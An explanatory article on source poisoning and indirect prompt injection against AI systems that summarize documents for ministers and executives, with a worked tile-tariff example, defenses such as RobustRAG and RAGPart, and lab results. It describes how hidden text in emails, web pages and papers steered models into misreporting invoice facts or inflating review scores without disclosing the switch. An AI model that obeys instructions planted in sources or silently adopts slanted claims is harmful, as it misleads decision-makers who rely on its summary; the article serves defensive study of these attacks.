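# Poisoning the Sources That AI Assistants Summarize for Executives and Officials

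## How an AI-written briefing is made and who can reach its sources

A briefing is a short document that tells a busy person what has happened and what could be done about it. Civil servants write briefings for ministers, analysts write them for generals, and chiefs of staff write them for chief executives. Over the past three years or so, language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, have taken over some of this work. A *briefing system* is software in which a language model gathers or receives sources and writes a summary or report for a decision-maker. It can be as simple as a chatbot to which an official uploads three attachments. More elaborate systems, called *deep-research agents*, plan many searches, read the results and write a long report with citations.

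Much of what these systems read comes from people outside the organization that runs them, and some of those people have a strong interest in the briefing's conclusions. *Source poisoning* means placing or altering material in the sources a briefing system reads so that its output favors a chosen conclusion. Governments and businesses have always received slanted evidence, from lobbyists for example, and their staff have had to allow for it. But a program now does some of the first reading, and the person who would once have noticed that a paper came from an interested party, or that something in it was odd, may see only the program's summary.

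### One morning note, step by step

Suppose a trade minister has a call at ten o'clock with her counterpart in a neighboring country, which has threatened tariffs on her country's ceramic tiles. At seven, an official in her office asks the department's briefing system for one page on what changed overnight, how badly the tariffs would hurt domestic tile makers, and whether the minister should settle now or hold out.

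Outsiders normally cannot add text to the request itself, but an official may paste in a paragraph from someone's email to explain what she wants. Some systems also process a whole inbox on a schedule, without anyone typing a request.

*Retrieval* is the step in which the system searches a document store or the web and passes the results to the model. Suppose it finds 140 items. Some are emails, which anyone who knows the department's address can send. Others are documents submitted to the department, such as a paper from the tile makers' association, a legal opinion from an importer's law firm, and a note from the neighboring country's embassy. These groups are entitled to submit documents, but they have an obvious interest in the outcome. Other items are web pages from newspapers, research institutes, company press offices, and anyone who has bought a domain name. *User-generated content*,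 meaning pages the public can write to, such as forum threads and wiki articles, is even easier to add, usually requiring only an account. The system also draws on a commercial supplier's data feed of tile prices and import volumes. Both the supplier and the firms that report figures to it can change the numbers.

How many of these people can reach a given system depends on its design. Few could reach Redbox, a tool that Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) built for civil servants. According to DSIT's *Redbox*, an official record from April 2025, the tool did not search the internet or follow hyperlinks, and worked only on what its users typed, pasted or uploaded. DBT Assist, which the Department for Business and Trade developed from Redbox, can search government sources and the web, according to the department's *From Redbox to DBT Assist*. In principle, a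 web publisher can therefore get a page into DBT Assist without a civil servant supplying it, as Redbox required.

Even a tool with no web access, such as Redbox, can take in a lot of text written by outsiders. Users gave Redbox 7,000 documents in February 2025, and DSIT mentions invoices, grant evaluations and extracts from Zendesk, a program for handling customer queries, among the material it had processed. Suppliers write invoices, and people with complaints or questions write much of the text in a query system.

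*Exposure* occurs when a system retrieves poisoned material and shows it to the model. Poisoning fails without exposure, and may fail even with it, because the system still has to choose what to use. A model can take in only so much text at once. DSIT gave the limits of the models behind Redbox as 128,000 to 1 million tokens, or roughly 96,000 to 750,000 words at about three-quarters of an English word per token. A sensible system also discards what looks irrelevant well before it reaches that limit. Suppose it keeps 22 of the 140 items. Outsiders do not operate the ranking, but they supply the documents it ranks, and three documents that repeat one assertion can look like three independent sources. The problem is worse in a *data void*, a subject with so little reliable material that a few poor sources dominate search results. Tile tariffs between two mid-sized countries might well be one.

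Next the system shortens each item to a few sentences. The association's eleven-page paper explains that the association surveyed its own members, that a third of them replied, and that half of those who replied thought they might close within a year. In the summary, this becomes "half of domestic tile makers would close within a year." The software hasn't quite invented anything, but it has removed the details that would have made the reader doubt the figure. Some details can be lost before the text reaches the model. Redbox converted every file to plain text, and DSIT warned that pictures, headings, tables and footnotes could be lost in the conversion. A letterhead is often a picture, so the clearest sign of who wrote a document may be lost at this stage.

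The model then merges the 22 short versions into one account, resolves or passes over the disagreements between them, and drafts a recommendation. No outsider types anything at this stage, but outsiders' words are now in the same stream of text as the official's request, and the model has no fully reliable way to keep the two apart. *Adoption* occurs when the model presents the planted conclusion as the final report's own. If the model writes that the tile makers' association warns of closures, it has only reported a claim, and the minister can weigh the source. It would be adopting the claim if it wrote, without attribution, that half the industry will close and she should settle today.

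The official reads the page, changes what she thinks is wrong and sends it up. *From Redbox to DBT Assist* (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026) states that when civil servants use an AI-generated summary in a submission to a minister, "their name is on it." The tool it describes helps by citing sources down to the page. After the call, somebody files the note, and next week's search may well find it. By then the association's figure is a statement in one of the department's own documents.

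### Instructions, planted claims, corrupted training and plain error

Someone who wants the note to recommend an early settlement could use *indirect prompt injection*, which means placing instructions in material that a user asks a model to read. The model may follow them as if the user had given them. For example, an importer's email might contain a passage telling the software to leave out the case for holding out. The injection is "indirect" because it arrives through a source; in a direct injection, the user types the instructions into the chatbot. Someone could also use a *planted claim*, a false or slanted statement put into a source as ordinary content, with no instruction to the model. The closure figure would be a planted claim if the association had made it up to get the minister to settle sooner.

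Planted instructions and planted claims call for different defenses. A trade paper has no honest reason to include instructions for software, so engineers can try to detect them, or to build models that ignore them, without knowing anything about tiles. A planted claim looks like every other sentence in the paper. Even a model that ignored every planted instruction would need other evidence to judge whether half the tile makers are about to close, and in a data void it may not have any.

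Corrupting a model's training data is a separate problem from source poisoning. Developers train a language model on an enormous body of text, usually long before anyone in a trade department uses it. An adversary who slips material into that text changes the model itself, and the change can affect any user who asks about the subject until the developer retrains or replaces the model. Source poisoning leaves the model unchanged, so removing the association's paper from the folder and rerunning the request gets rid of the claim, unless an earlier note that repeats it is already in the files. A single web page could do both if a briefing system retrieves it today and a developer collects it for training next year, but removing the page from the search results would then solve only the retrieval problem.

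Models also make mistakes without any manipulation. They drop a "not," attach a figure to the wrong country, or make up a source. The minister can't tell such an error from a successful manipulation without checking the sources. If no source contains the closure figure, the model probably introduced it. If one does, the error came from the source, but the association may simply have miscounted. A claim is planted only if somebody put it there to sway the result, and that intent is seldom clear from the text. This makes real cases hard to count.

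### Documented use in government and business

By 2024, the CIA was using AI to triage, translate and transcribe material for its analysts (Aspen Institute, 2024). On April 9, 2026, the agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in a speech that the CIA had run more than 300 AI projects the year before and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Eight days later, Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) went further and reported that no humans were involved, though later in the article it says only that this "may be the first."

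Even if the stronger wording is right and software generated the report, a human analyst may still have set the question, picked the sources and checked the result. Ellis promised in the same speech that the AI "coworkers" planned for the agency's analysts would not do the thinking for them, although they would help to draft key judgments. Neither outlet reported what the document was about or what material the software had read, so the disclosure does not show whether an outsider could have reached its sources. It does show that the agency is moving toward wider use of AI. *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said the agency must not wait for a risk-free approach to new technology, because none exists.

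Elsewhere in Washington, the evidence is more about who has access to AI tools than about how they use them. In December 2025 the Pentagon chose a Google system for its roughly three million civilian and military staff, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Picks Google AI Platform for Its Millions of Employees* (2025). The Senate has approved Gemini, ChatGPT and Copilot, according to TechRadar's *‘Anthropic’s Claude models are no longer available’*.

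Britain has published more detail. By February 2025, about 2,000 people in the Cabinet Office, DSIT and the prime minister's office were using Redbox, and DSIT counted summarizing among its main uses. The government team that built Redbox retired the code in December 2025. In May 2026, Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid 'strategic changes' to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026) reported on a letter in which Ian Murray, the minister for digital government, confirmed the end of Redbox and Parlex, a tool for searching and analyzing decades of parliamentary debate. Murray's reason was that widely available products had overtaken several of the pilots. The closures therefore did not mean that officials had stopped using AI.

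They did change who can write to the sources. Parlex searched parliamentary debates, so a person more or less had to speak in Parliament to get a sentence into them. Consult, one of the tools Murray kept, analyzes responses to public consultations, and anybody can respond to an open consultation. The trade department's DBT Assist falls somewhere between the two. Dennen and Chernbumroong describe a feature that checks the argument and evidence in ministerial submissions, and another, still in development in February 2026, that uses precedents to plan trade negotiations. Both are fairly close to the invented minister's note.

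Murray answered a parliamentary question about chatbots on June 9, 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Department for Culture, Media and Sport* (2026). Ministers, their political advisers and officials may use only the generative AI tools that their department has approved, and they may not use consumer versions unless a department has specifically cleared them. The culture department allows a secure version of Gemini for all official duties. These rules establish what ministers may use, but not what they actually use. The protections that Murray listed keep the department's data from leaking or from training public models. Approving a tool on those grounds does nothing in particular to protect it against misleading documents. In April a colleague, Kanishka Narayan, stated that DSIT's ministers had not used AI to draft legislation or policy in the past 12 months (Parallel Parliament,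 *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, 2026). The question was about drafting, so the answer could be true even if those ministers had read AI summaries throughout the year.

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) is a good survey of business leaders by people who do not sell AI. Between November 2025 and January 2026, the researchers put the same questions to senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, mostly through panels that central banks run. In a typical working week, 28% of them did not use AI, 41% used it for up to an hour, 24% for one to five hours and 7% for longer. The average was an hour and a half. In Britain, where the researchers had asked before, the share of non-users fell from 45% to 25% in less than a year.

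An hour and a half a week does not suggest that executives have stopped reading. The figure covers all personal use of AI, including drafting, so they must spend even less time on AI summaries. But it excludes AI-written text that reaches them through their staff, so the minister in the example would count as a non-user on the morning of her call.

*Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026) reports a March 2025 survey of 3,362 public-sector workers, 68% of whom had used generative AI at work. More than half of those users used it to read, review or edit documents, and use was higher among supervisors (77%) than among the people they supervised (62%). The respondents came from an online panel and are probably keener on technology than most public-sector workers, so these figures may be too high. In the EU countries, 65% had used generative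 AI but only 19% said their organization had adopted AI of any kind, a gap too wide for that bias alone to explain. Where workers bring their own tools, nobody in the organization has decided which sources those tools may read.

### Why a decision-maker's summary attracts manipulation

Someone who wants the tile dispute settled has to persuade only the minister, far fewer people than it takes to swing an election. The note on her desk at half past nine may be the last thing she reads about the dispute. Errors in private notes also escape the correction that public errors get. If a newspaper printed the closure figure, rival lobbyists, economists and tile makers would dispute it within hours, but perhaps four people will see the minister's note before she acts on it.

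She also depends on the page more than an ordinary reader would. *ai and expertise*, an article by the pseudonymous Martin from the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, defines intelligence as a form of delegation. Decision-makers rely on a service to observe and interpret for them because they cannot sit in on a foreign government's deliberations. A minister who cannot visit every tile factory delegates in the same way. With a human analyst, she can at least probe how well he knows the subject. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, warns that fluent and confident machine prose makes this kind of judgment much harder.

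Some leaders are not inclined to question what AI tells them. *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* (Peck, 2026) reports an August 2026 survey of US office workers who use AI, conducted by the workplace research company Charter. Of the 503 executives surveyed, 32.8% said they trusted AI more than their own judgment, compared with 34.8% of middle managers and 16.3% of staff who manage nobody. The survey covered only people who already use AI, and it does not establish that anyone followed bad advice. The results would still encourage an outsider deciding whose reading to tamper with.

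Readers of a briefing often do not open the original documents, partly because the software is meant to spare them that work. DSIT advised Redbox users to check its output before relying on it and put a reminder under every response. It also listed among the tool's main benefits tasks that seem unmanageable by hand, such as sifting huge volumes of information across numerous documents. Output from such tasks is hard to check, since an official who turned to the system because she could not read 140 documents before ten o'clock cannot check its work by reading them.

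## What theory says about telling evidence from manipulation

The official therefore has to rely on the software to notice when someone has written a document to steer it. Laboratory tests can measure how well a particular model does this. Theory is more useful for finding limits that apply to every model and for identifying which defenses could offer guarantees.

### Instructions and sources in one stream

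A briefing system joins its developer's standing instructions, the official's request and the text of the sources into one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The language model then predicts what comes next, one token at a time. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the idea of indirect prompt injection and argued that feeding retrieved text to a model blurs the line between data and instructions. They listed altered summaries among the likely harms, since a planted instruction could make a model misreport a document or hide a source. They thought the danger was greatest when the original was hard to check, for example because it was long or in a foreign language, as many of the documents officials receive are.

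A similar problem arose earlier with SQL, a language many websites use to query their databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form field meant for a surname, for example, and the database runs it. The fix is a parameterized query, which sends the command and the surname separately so that the database never treats the surname as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned that language models may never get an equivalent fix, because inside the model there is no data and no instruction, "only ever 'next token'."

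David C prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy." A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its special privileges for someone who lacks them. On this view, engineers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy but can only reduce the risk with a language model, and an organization that cannot tolerate the remaining risk should perhaps not use one for the job. The security writer Bruce Schneier wrote more bluntly in *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* (2025) that "we have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks."

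Developers label a model's input to show where the user's words end and a retrieved page begins. But Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models identify the speaker largely by how the text sounds, even when the label indicates a different speaker.

A model receives instructions and source text in the same stream, so it cannot guarantee, as a parameterized query does, that data will never be treated as a command. But the theory does not show that a model must obey what it reads. A civil servant reads both her minister's requests and lobbyists' letters, and seldom confuses them. How often a model confuses instructions with source text depends on its training and design, and developers can reduce the error rate.

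Another defense is to change how the model represents source text. A model starts by turning each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and normally a word gets the same embedding wherever it appears. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) rotated the embeddings of source text to distinguish it from instructions from the model's first layer onward. After ordinary training with no examples of attacks, the average success rate of planted instructions fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark, but only from 45% to 36% on another. The method also relies on the surrounding software to label instructions and source text correctly. If an official pastes a lobbyist's paragraph into her own request, the software will mark it as an instruction.

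Other defenses have drawbacks for briefings. According to the review *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), training a model to rank instructions by their origin reduces the risk without removing it. Processing outside material in a separate context works better, but makes it harder to combine information from several sources, which is most of what a briefing system is for. David C puts more weight on limits that ordinary software enforces, such as giving a model that reads a stranger's email no more powers than the stranger has. That would stop a hijacked assistant from sending out the department's files. It would do little to protect the trade minister, because an assistant that can only write text could still advise her to settle today.

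### A false claim is still data

Even if engineers could perfectly separate instructions from data, the tile makers' closure figure would still get through, because it is data and the model is supposed to use data. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. Whether the model should rely on that sentence depends on whether she did approve it, and a defense that always ignores the sentence will also ignore every genuine approval.

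To show the gap, the researchers wrote 4,200 pairs of emails that differed in a single clause, which in one version claimed an authority the user had not granted. They then ran two of Meta's injection detectors on the emails. The detectors ranked a randomly chosen false-authority email above a randomly chosen neutral one 43% and 59% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The test was hardly fair to the detectors, which saw only the emails and not what the user had authorized, but a filter on incoming documents usually lacks that information too.

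Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also offer a short proof that some of this is unavoidable. Applied to the tile dispute, the proof compares two possible worlds. In one, half the tile makers will close and the association has reported this honestly. In the other, the association invented the figure, but the briefing system receives identical input. The system must therefore state the closures as fact with the same probability, *p*, in both worlds. It misleads the minister with probability *p* in the dishonest world and withholds a true warning with probability 1 − *p* in the honest one. These two error rates always add up to 1, so developers can lower one only by raising the other.

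The solution is to gather more evidence. Telephoning ten tile makers, for example, would probably make the two worlds distinguishable. The proof does not establish that indistinguishable worlds always exist, which is an acknowledged limit. Whether they exist depends on which checks a system can run, and each check covers only some claims. For instance, a digital signature can confirm that the association sent the paper, but not that its survey was sound.

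The proof concerns software that must either act or hold back. A summary can instead attribute the closure figure to the association, which is accurate whether or not the closures happen. But attribution does not help with the recommendation, because advice to settle or hold out has to rest on some view of whether the closures will happen.

### When three sources are one source

People who cannot verify a claim usually look for a second source. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much that should help. Suppose an official starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that half the tile makers will close, which is odds of 1 to 9. Three trade papers then report that they will. Suppose also that a paper that looked into the matter would print such a report 80% of the time if it were true and 20% if it were false. A report from such a paper is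 then four times as likely if the claim is true, so it multiplies the odds by 4.

If each paper made its own inquiries, the odds become 1/9 × 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 9, a probability of about 88%. If the second and third papers just reprinted the first, they would have carried the figure whether it was true or false. Once the official has read the original, each reprint therefore multiplies the odds by 1, and the odds stay at 4 to 9, a probability of about 31%.

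In an intermediate case, each later paper has an even chance of reprinting the first and otherwise makes its own inquiries. Each would then carry the figure 90% of the time if the figure is true and 60% of the time if it is false, so each paper that carries it multiplies the odds that it is true by 1.5.

| How the three papers came by the figure | Odds multiplied by | Justified probability |
|---|---|---|
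| Each made its own inquiries | 4 × 4 × 4 | 88% |
| The later two each had an even chance of copying the first | 4 × 1.5 × 1.5 | 50% |
| The later two copied the first | 4 × 1 × 1 | 31% |
| The later two copied, and the first would have printed it true or false | 1 × 1 × 1 | 10% |

A summarizer that counts every copy as independent confirmation will report 88% where 31% is justified, and with five copies it will report more than 99%. Treating all agreement as copying is no safer, because it discards good evidence when the papers did their own work. The correct probability depends on who copied whom, which may not be clear from the articles themselves.

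Language models do not work through Bayes' rule when they summarize, and nobody knows what multiplier, if any, describes their behavior. Some evidence suggests that repetition influences them. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work published between January 2023 and September 2026, cites a test by Bi and colleagues in which search agents became worse at recognizing suspicious pages when the pages supported one another. Luo and colleagues also built a defense that discounted ideas traceable to a single website. It helped a little until the idea appeared on a second site. They suggest better signs of independence, such as links between publishers, the history of each page and the date on which a claim first appeared.

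### What a vote can guarantee

Some defenses limit how much any single source can do, without trying to recognize bad ones. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposed the first such defense with a mathematical guarantee for written answers. (RAG, short for retrieval-augmented generation, refers to systems that search first and answer afterward.) An ordinary system gives the model every passage at once, so one bad passage can affect how the model handles the others. The paper's system, RobustRAG, has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers. A bad passage, whether it contains an instruction or a false claim, can spoil only the answer drawn from it.

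The guarantee is easiest to see with a multiple-choice question. Suppose the model answers separately from each of nine sound passages on how many tile makers will close, giving six votes for "under a tenth," two for "about half" and one for "about a quarter." The leading answer is four votes ahead, and a tenth passage can add only one vote to the runner-up, whatever it contains, so the result stands. In general, the result is safe if the leader's margin among the sound passages is larger than the number of bad ones. Only sound passages still on the list count toward that margin, because a planted passage can push a sound one off it.

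Written answers are harder to count because two of them may say the same thing in different words. RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from the answers, counts each keyword once per answer and drops the rare ones. It then has the model write a final answer from the rest, without giving it the passages again. Another version of the system works token by token. Each passage yields a probability for every possible next token, and the system adds up each token's probabilities across the passages. No probability can exceed 1, which limits how much any one passage can affect the result.

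The researchers tested the defense with Mistral-7B, a small model of the time, on short questions about the news. The model read ten passages for each question, and an attacker could control one of them. When nobody interfered, it answered 71% of the questions correctly with the defense and 69% without it. For 38% of the questions, the researchers could prove that nothing an attacker wrote in that one passage would make the defended system's answer wrong. The undefended system had no such guarantee for any question. However, each proof requires the correct answer and a set of clean passages. An official asking a real question has neither, so she cannot tell whether the guarantee covers it.

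Xiang and colleagues say that useful, sound passages must outnumber malicious ones, because otherwise even a human relying on the passages could not answer correctly. When five of the ten passages were bad, the guarantee fell to zero. They consider a small number of bad passages realistic for web search, because an attacker is unlikely to control all the top results. That assumption is much less safe in a data void or in a folder of submissions from interested parties. The vote also doesn't correct for copying. If three newspapers reprint a planted figure, the system receives three bad passages, even though the attacker had to fool only one editor.

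Long reports are also harder for RobustRAG to handle. To estimate what the tariffs would cost, a system may need the tariff rate from one document, export volumes from another and profit margins from a third. If the model reads each document alone, it might answer only "I don't know" each time. RobustRAG can let the model read several passages together as a group, but larger groups mean fewer votes, and putting every passage in one group removes the defense. On a longer task, writing short biographies with no attack under way, an AI judge gave the undefended Mistral system 78 out of 100 and the defended versions between 63 and 71. Xiang and colleagues left for future work questions that require combining passages.

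A deep-research agent adds another difficulty, because its searches in each round depend on what it read in the previous one. Luo and colleagues point out that RobustRAG's guarantee covers a single round of retrieval. One planted page might be outvoted and still lead the agent to search for more on closures, and the original guarantee doesn't limit how many bad passages that second search returns.

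Later work has changed how the passages are combined more than it has relaxed the assumption about how many are poisoned. *PRA-RAG* (2026) draws groups of three texts from the search results and merges the model's internal representations of them. Its standard test poisons 20% of eight texts, rounded down to one.

### Moving the defense to the search

Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025) object in *RAGPart & RAGMask* that RobustRAG is impractical for real systems because it needs many retrieved documents that can each answer the question alone, and it has to run the model once for every passage or group. They put their defenses in the search step instead, where the models are smaller and need less compute. Many search tools turn the query and each document into embeddings and return the documents whose embeddings are closest to the query's. An attacker can add text to a document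 to move its embedding closer.

RAGPart cuts each document into fragments, embeds each one, and averages the embeddings in different combinations. For example, three fragments taken two at a time give three versions of the document. The system searches each set of versions and keeps the documents that turn up most often, so text packed into one fragment has less influence on the results. Its companion, RAGMask, hides short stretches of a document one at a time. If hiding a stretch sharply reduces the document's match with the query, the system removes that stretch and ranks the document again.

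Both defenses reduced the retrieval of poisoned documents in tests on two collections, but RAGPart loses the guarantee of the voting scheme it builds on. That scheme is provably safe when fewer than about half the fragments are bad. Pathmanathan and colleagues acknowledge that this no longer holds once the search returns several documents. Returning only one would restore the guarantee but make the system much less useful, and a ministerial note that draws on 22 items cannot work that way.

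The attackers in these experiments also took documents unrelated to the query and added text to get them retrieved. The tile association's paper is entirely about tile makers, so all of its fragments match the query, and neither method is likely to push it down the list. Defenses of this kind can reduce exposure to irrelevant material forced into the results, but they do little against a slanted document on the right subject.

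### Weak points and laundered citations

Luo and colleagues divide the work of a deep-research agent into retrieval, planning, evidence integration and report generation, and examine what can go wrong at each stage. During retrieval, the agent may read a page that an outsider has published or edited. During planning, what the agent has already read can change what it searches for next. When the agent weighs its evidence, coordinated pages can create a false appearance of agreement, and the finished report can then make a bad source look credible. Many of the defenses they reviewed assume that manipulation contains instructions, that most of the evidence is sound, or that authoritative sites are hard to tamper with, and a capable adversary can break these assumptions.

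Only nine of the 34 studies in the survey dealt with planning, and none tested poisoned sources from start to finish on a commercial deep-research product. The survey is therefore more useful for identifying possible dangers than for ranking them.

Its most useful idea for readers of briefings is *citation laundering*, in which a poisoned source gains credibility from the sound citations around it. Suppose a report has 40 citations, one to a planted page, and an official opens five at random. She has a one-in-eight chance of opening the planted page. Otherwise, she finds five sound sources and reasonably trusts the other 35, including the planted page, a little more.

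Even if the official opens the planted page, she will find that it supports the sentence in the report. Software that checks citations has the same limitation, because it checks whether the report matches its source, not whether the source is true. Such checks are still useful. Luo and colleagues cite a 2023 measurement by Liu and colleagues in which sources fully supported only about half the sentences from AI search engines, with no attacker involved. But a tool that cites specific pages, as DBT Assist does, would take her straight to the closure figure in the association's paper, exactly as the note reported it.

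## Laboratory tests of hidden instructions in emails and documents

Anyone who opens the tile association's paper can read the closure figure, but an instruction to the software can stay hidden because emails, web pages and PDFs often contain text that they do not display. A briefing system may read all of it. Researchers can test the effect fairly easily by giving the same model a document and a copy that looks identical to a person but contains an instruction. If the model produces the requested output only from the copy, the instruction very probably caused it.

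### One email, ten times

The security company Forcepoint ran such a test in August 2026. Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* describes an add-in for Outlook, Microsoft's email program, that sent each email to Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and asked only for a summary. Gibney wrote an email about an invoice and a second version that looked almost identical on screen. The recipient would see 537 characters of the second version, but the add-in sent the model 1,009. The hidden text contained instructions to report different details and not to mention the switch.

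Gibney decided before the runs what would count as success, then had the model summarize each version ten times. All ten summaries of the altered email gave a false date and time and an invoice amount of €46,200, more than five times the real one. None gave the real deadline or contact, or contained any sign that the email contradicted itself. All ten summaries of the clean email got the deadline and contact right and contained none of the false details.

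The test proves that a hidden instruction can replace the facts in a summary without leaving a trace in it, but not how often that would happen elsewhere. Gibney fixed the criteria in advance, which ruled out redefining success afterwards, but used only one email. Gibney also turned off the randomness in the model's choice of words to make the result easy to reproduce. A model set up that way gives nearly the same answer every time, so the ten successes are closer to a single result repeated than to ten separate trials.

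Forcepoint sells protection against such attacks, so it had a reason to publish a dramatic result. Gibney still acknowledges the test's limits, calling the unguarded setup "the most vulnerable way a system like this could be built." A blog post by ReversingLabs, another security company, is less cautious. It reports Gibney as saying that the attack succeeds reliably "in production conditions," but the test could not establish this because it was run in an isolated laboratory with made-up data.

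Gibney also points out that the altered email combined invisible text with an instruction, and that the test included neither alone. If the model would have repeated a hidden false amount without any instruction, training it to ignore instructions in emails would not have kept that amount out of the summary.

### Web pages

Verma and Yadav (2025), in *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs*, built 282 web pages, half of them with an instruction hidden in the page's code, and had two models summarize each page in a paragraph. They read the summaries and judged that the instruction had worked on 41 of 140 pages with Meta's Llama 4 Scout (29%) and 22 of 140 with Google's Gemma 9B (16%). Four of the eight methods they used to hide the text never worked on either model.

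These rates count any effect that the instruction asked for, including harmless ones. In the example that Verma and Yadav describe at length, the model summarized a page of customer reviews in the voice of a pirate, which an official would notice. Verma and Yadav mention factual errors among the effects but do not count them separately, so it is unclear how often a hidden instruction changed a fact.

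The researchers also measured how similar in meaning the summaries of the clean and altered pages were, on a scale where 1 means identical. The averages for the two models were almost the same, 0.70 and 0.69, even though the instructions had worked nearly twice as often on one model as on the other. The scores probably reflected mostly the ordinary differences between any two summaries. A department that compared summaries automatically to catch manipulation would have the same problem.

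### Papers that ask for a good review

Much of the other evidence comes from academic peer review, in which researchers read one another's papers and recommend whether a conference or journal should accept them. Some reviewers now leave the reading to a chatbot, and a few authors have hidden instructions in their papers to influence it. As in the trade minister's office, an interested party submits a long document and a busy person has software read it. The main difference is that most of these experiments measure a score, which is easy to count but reveals less about slanted prose.

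*Publish to Perish* (Collu, Salviati and colleagues, 2025) tested hidden instructions in 26 papers rejected by ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model then available in ChatGPT, reviewed each paper 40 times with a hidden instruction and 40 times without one. The average rating was 7.93 out of 10 without the instruction and 9.79 with it.

The rise is large, but GPT-4o was already giving rejected papers almost 8 out of 10 without manipulation. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, found the same leniency more widely. Simple hidden instructions pushed acceptance as high as 100%, but many models already accepted more than 95% of papers without them. In those models, the manipulation added less than five percentage points, and leniency was a bigger problem than hidden text for anyone relying on the reviews.

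Results also depended heavily on the product. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast, low-cost Google model, the instruction that had worked best on GPT-4o raised the average rating only from 7.23 to 7.78, while a different one raised it to 8.19. Collu and colleagues tested only two papers on that model. They also tried five instructions that real authors had hidden in their papers and found no measurable effect on GPT-4o's ratings. The researchers' own instructions worked better because the team had adapted them to each product. A count of hidden instructions in circulation would therefore overstate how many have any effect.

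Theocharopoulos, Kulkarni and Magimai.-Doss (2025) report the largest effects in *Multilingual Hidden Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM-Based Academic Reviewing*. They hid an instruction to reject in each of 484 papers accepted by ICML, another leading conference, and gave the first 6,000 characters of each paper to a version of Meta's Llama 3 that ran on a laptop. The English instruction changed the decision for 99.6% of the papers and cut the average score by about 6 points out of 10. For just over half of the papers, the model went from accepting to strongly rejecting. But the model was small and old and could reply only with a score and a verdict, so these results are weak evidence of what a current system would write in a page of prose.

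Its results in other languages are more useful. The same instruction changed 99.4% of decisions in Japanese, 98.3% in Chinese and 37% in Arabic. The Arabic figure is probably mostly noise, because the average score barely moved, and while 20% of decisions became harsher, about 17% became more lenient, which an instruction to reject is unlikely to have caused. Apparently, adding almost any text to a document can change a borderline decision. In any study like this one that doesn't also test a harmless inserted sentence as a control, some of the "successes" may be accidents.

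Google found a milder version of the language effect in its own model. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), researchers translated English attacks that had made an undefended Gemini 2.0 leak a passport number into German, Spanish, French and Chinese. Translation made 74% of the attacks less successful, but some that had been weak in English became stronger, most of all in Chinese. A foreign ministry whose system reads documents in a dozen languages could not assume that a defense tested in English works in the others.

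### The same instruction on twelve models

The best comparison across companies is *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), in which 12 models reviewed 898 papers from the machine-learning conferences ICLR and NeurIPS, with and without a hidden instruction to be favorable. A person looking at the altered paper would see only harmless words where the software read the instruction. For each model, the researchers counted how many of the papers it had originally scored below 8 out of 10 received a higher score with the instruction. The table gives the results for five of the models.

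| Model | Version dated | NeurIPS 2022 | ICLR 2023 | ICLR 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 96% | 92% | 26% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 10% | 13% | 9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | 74% | 73% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 13% | 8% | 7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | May 2026 | 79% | 74% | 76% |

OpenAI's models became much more resistant between 2024 and 2026. Google's small models did not, and the newest model in the study was among the easiest to influence, so a buyer can't assume that a recent model is safe. The comparison is imperfect because the models disagreed about which papers were weak. GPT-5.4 scored at least 88% of the papers at each conference below 8, while Gemini 3 Flash scored at most 44% below 8, so the 8% and 74% figures cover different sets of papers. That could explain some of the gap between them, but hardly most of it.

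Claude Haiku 4.5 also followed Gibney's hidden instruction ten times out of ten. Here the instruction raised the model's score for roughly one paper in ten, and some of those rises may be accidental, as explained above. The two tests differ in the task, the wording of the hidden text and the developer's instructions to the model, and neither study shows which difference mattered. GPT-4o-mini's results varied almost as much within a single study, from 96% at one conference to 26% at another. These figures suggest that a rate for how well a model resists injection applies only to a particular setup, although model makers and journalists often quote a single rate.

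### What Anthropic reports about newer models

None of these experiments used a model released after May 2026. For later models, the main evidence comes from system cards, the documents in which developers report their tests of a new model. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos 5 had achieved the best result to date on a prompt-injection benchmark run by an outside company, Gray Swan. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Mythos 5.1, published in September, calls it the company's most robust model to date on an external benchmark for indirect injection. Among its cheaper models, Anthropic found Sonnet 5 more resistant than Sonnet 4.6.

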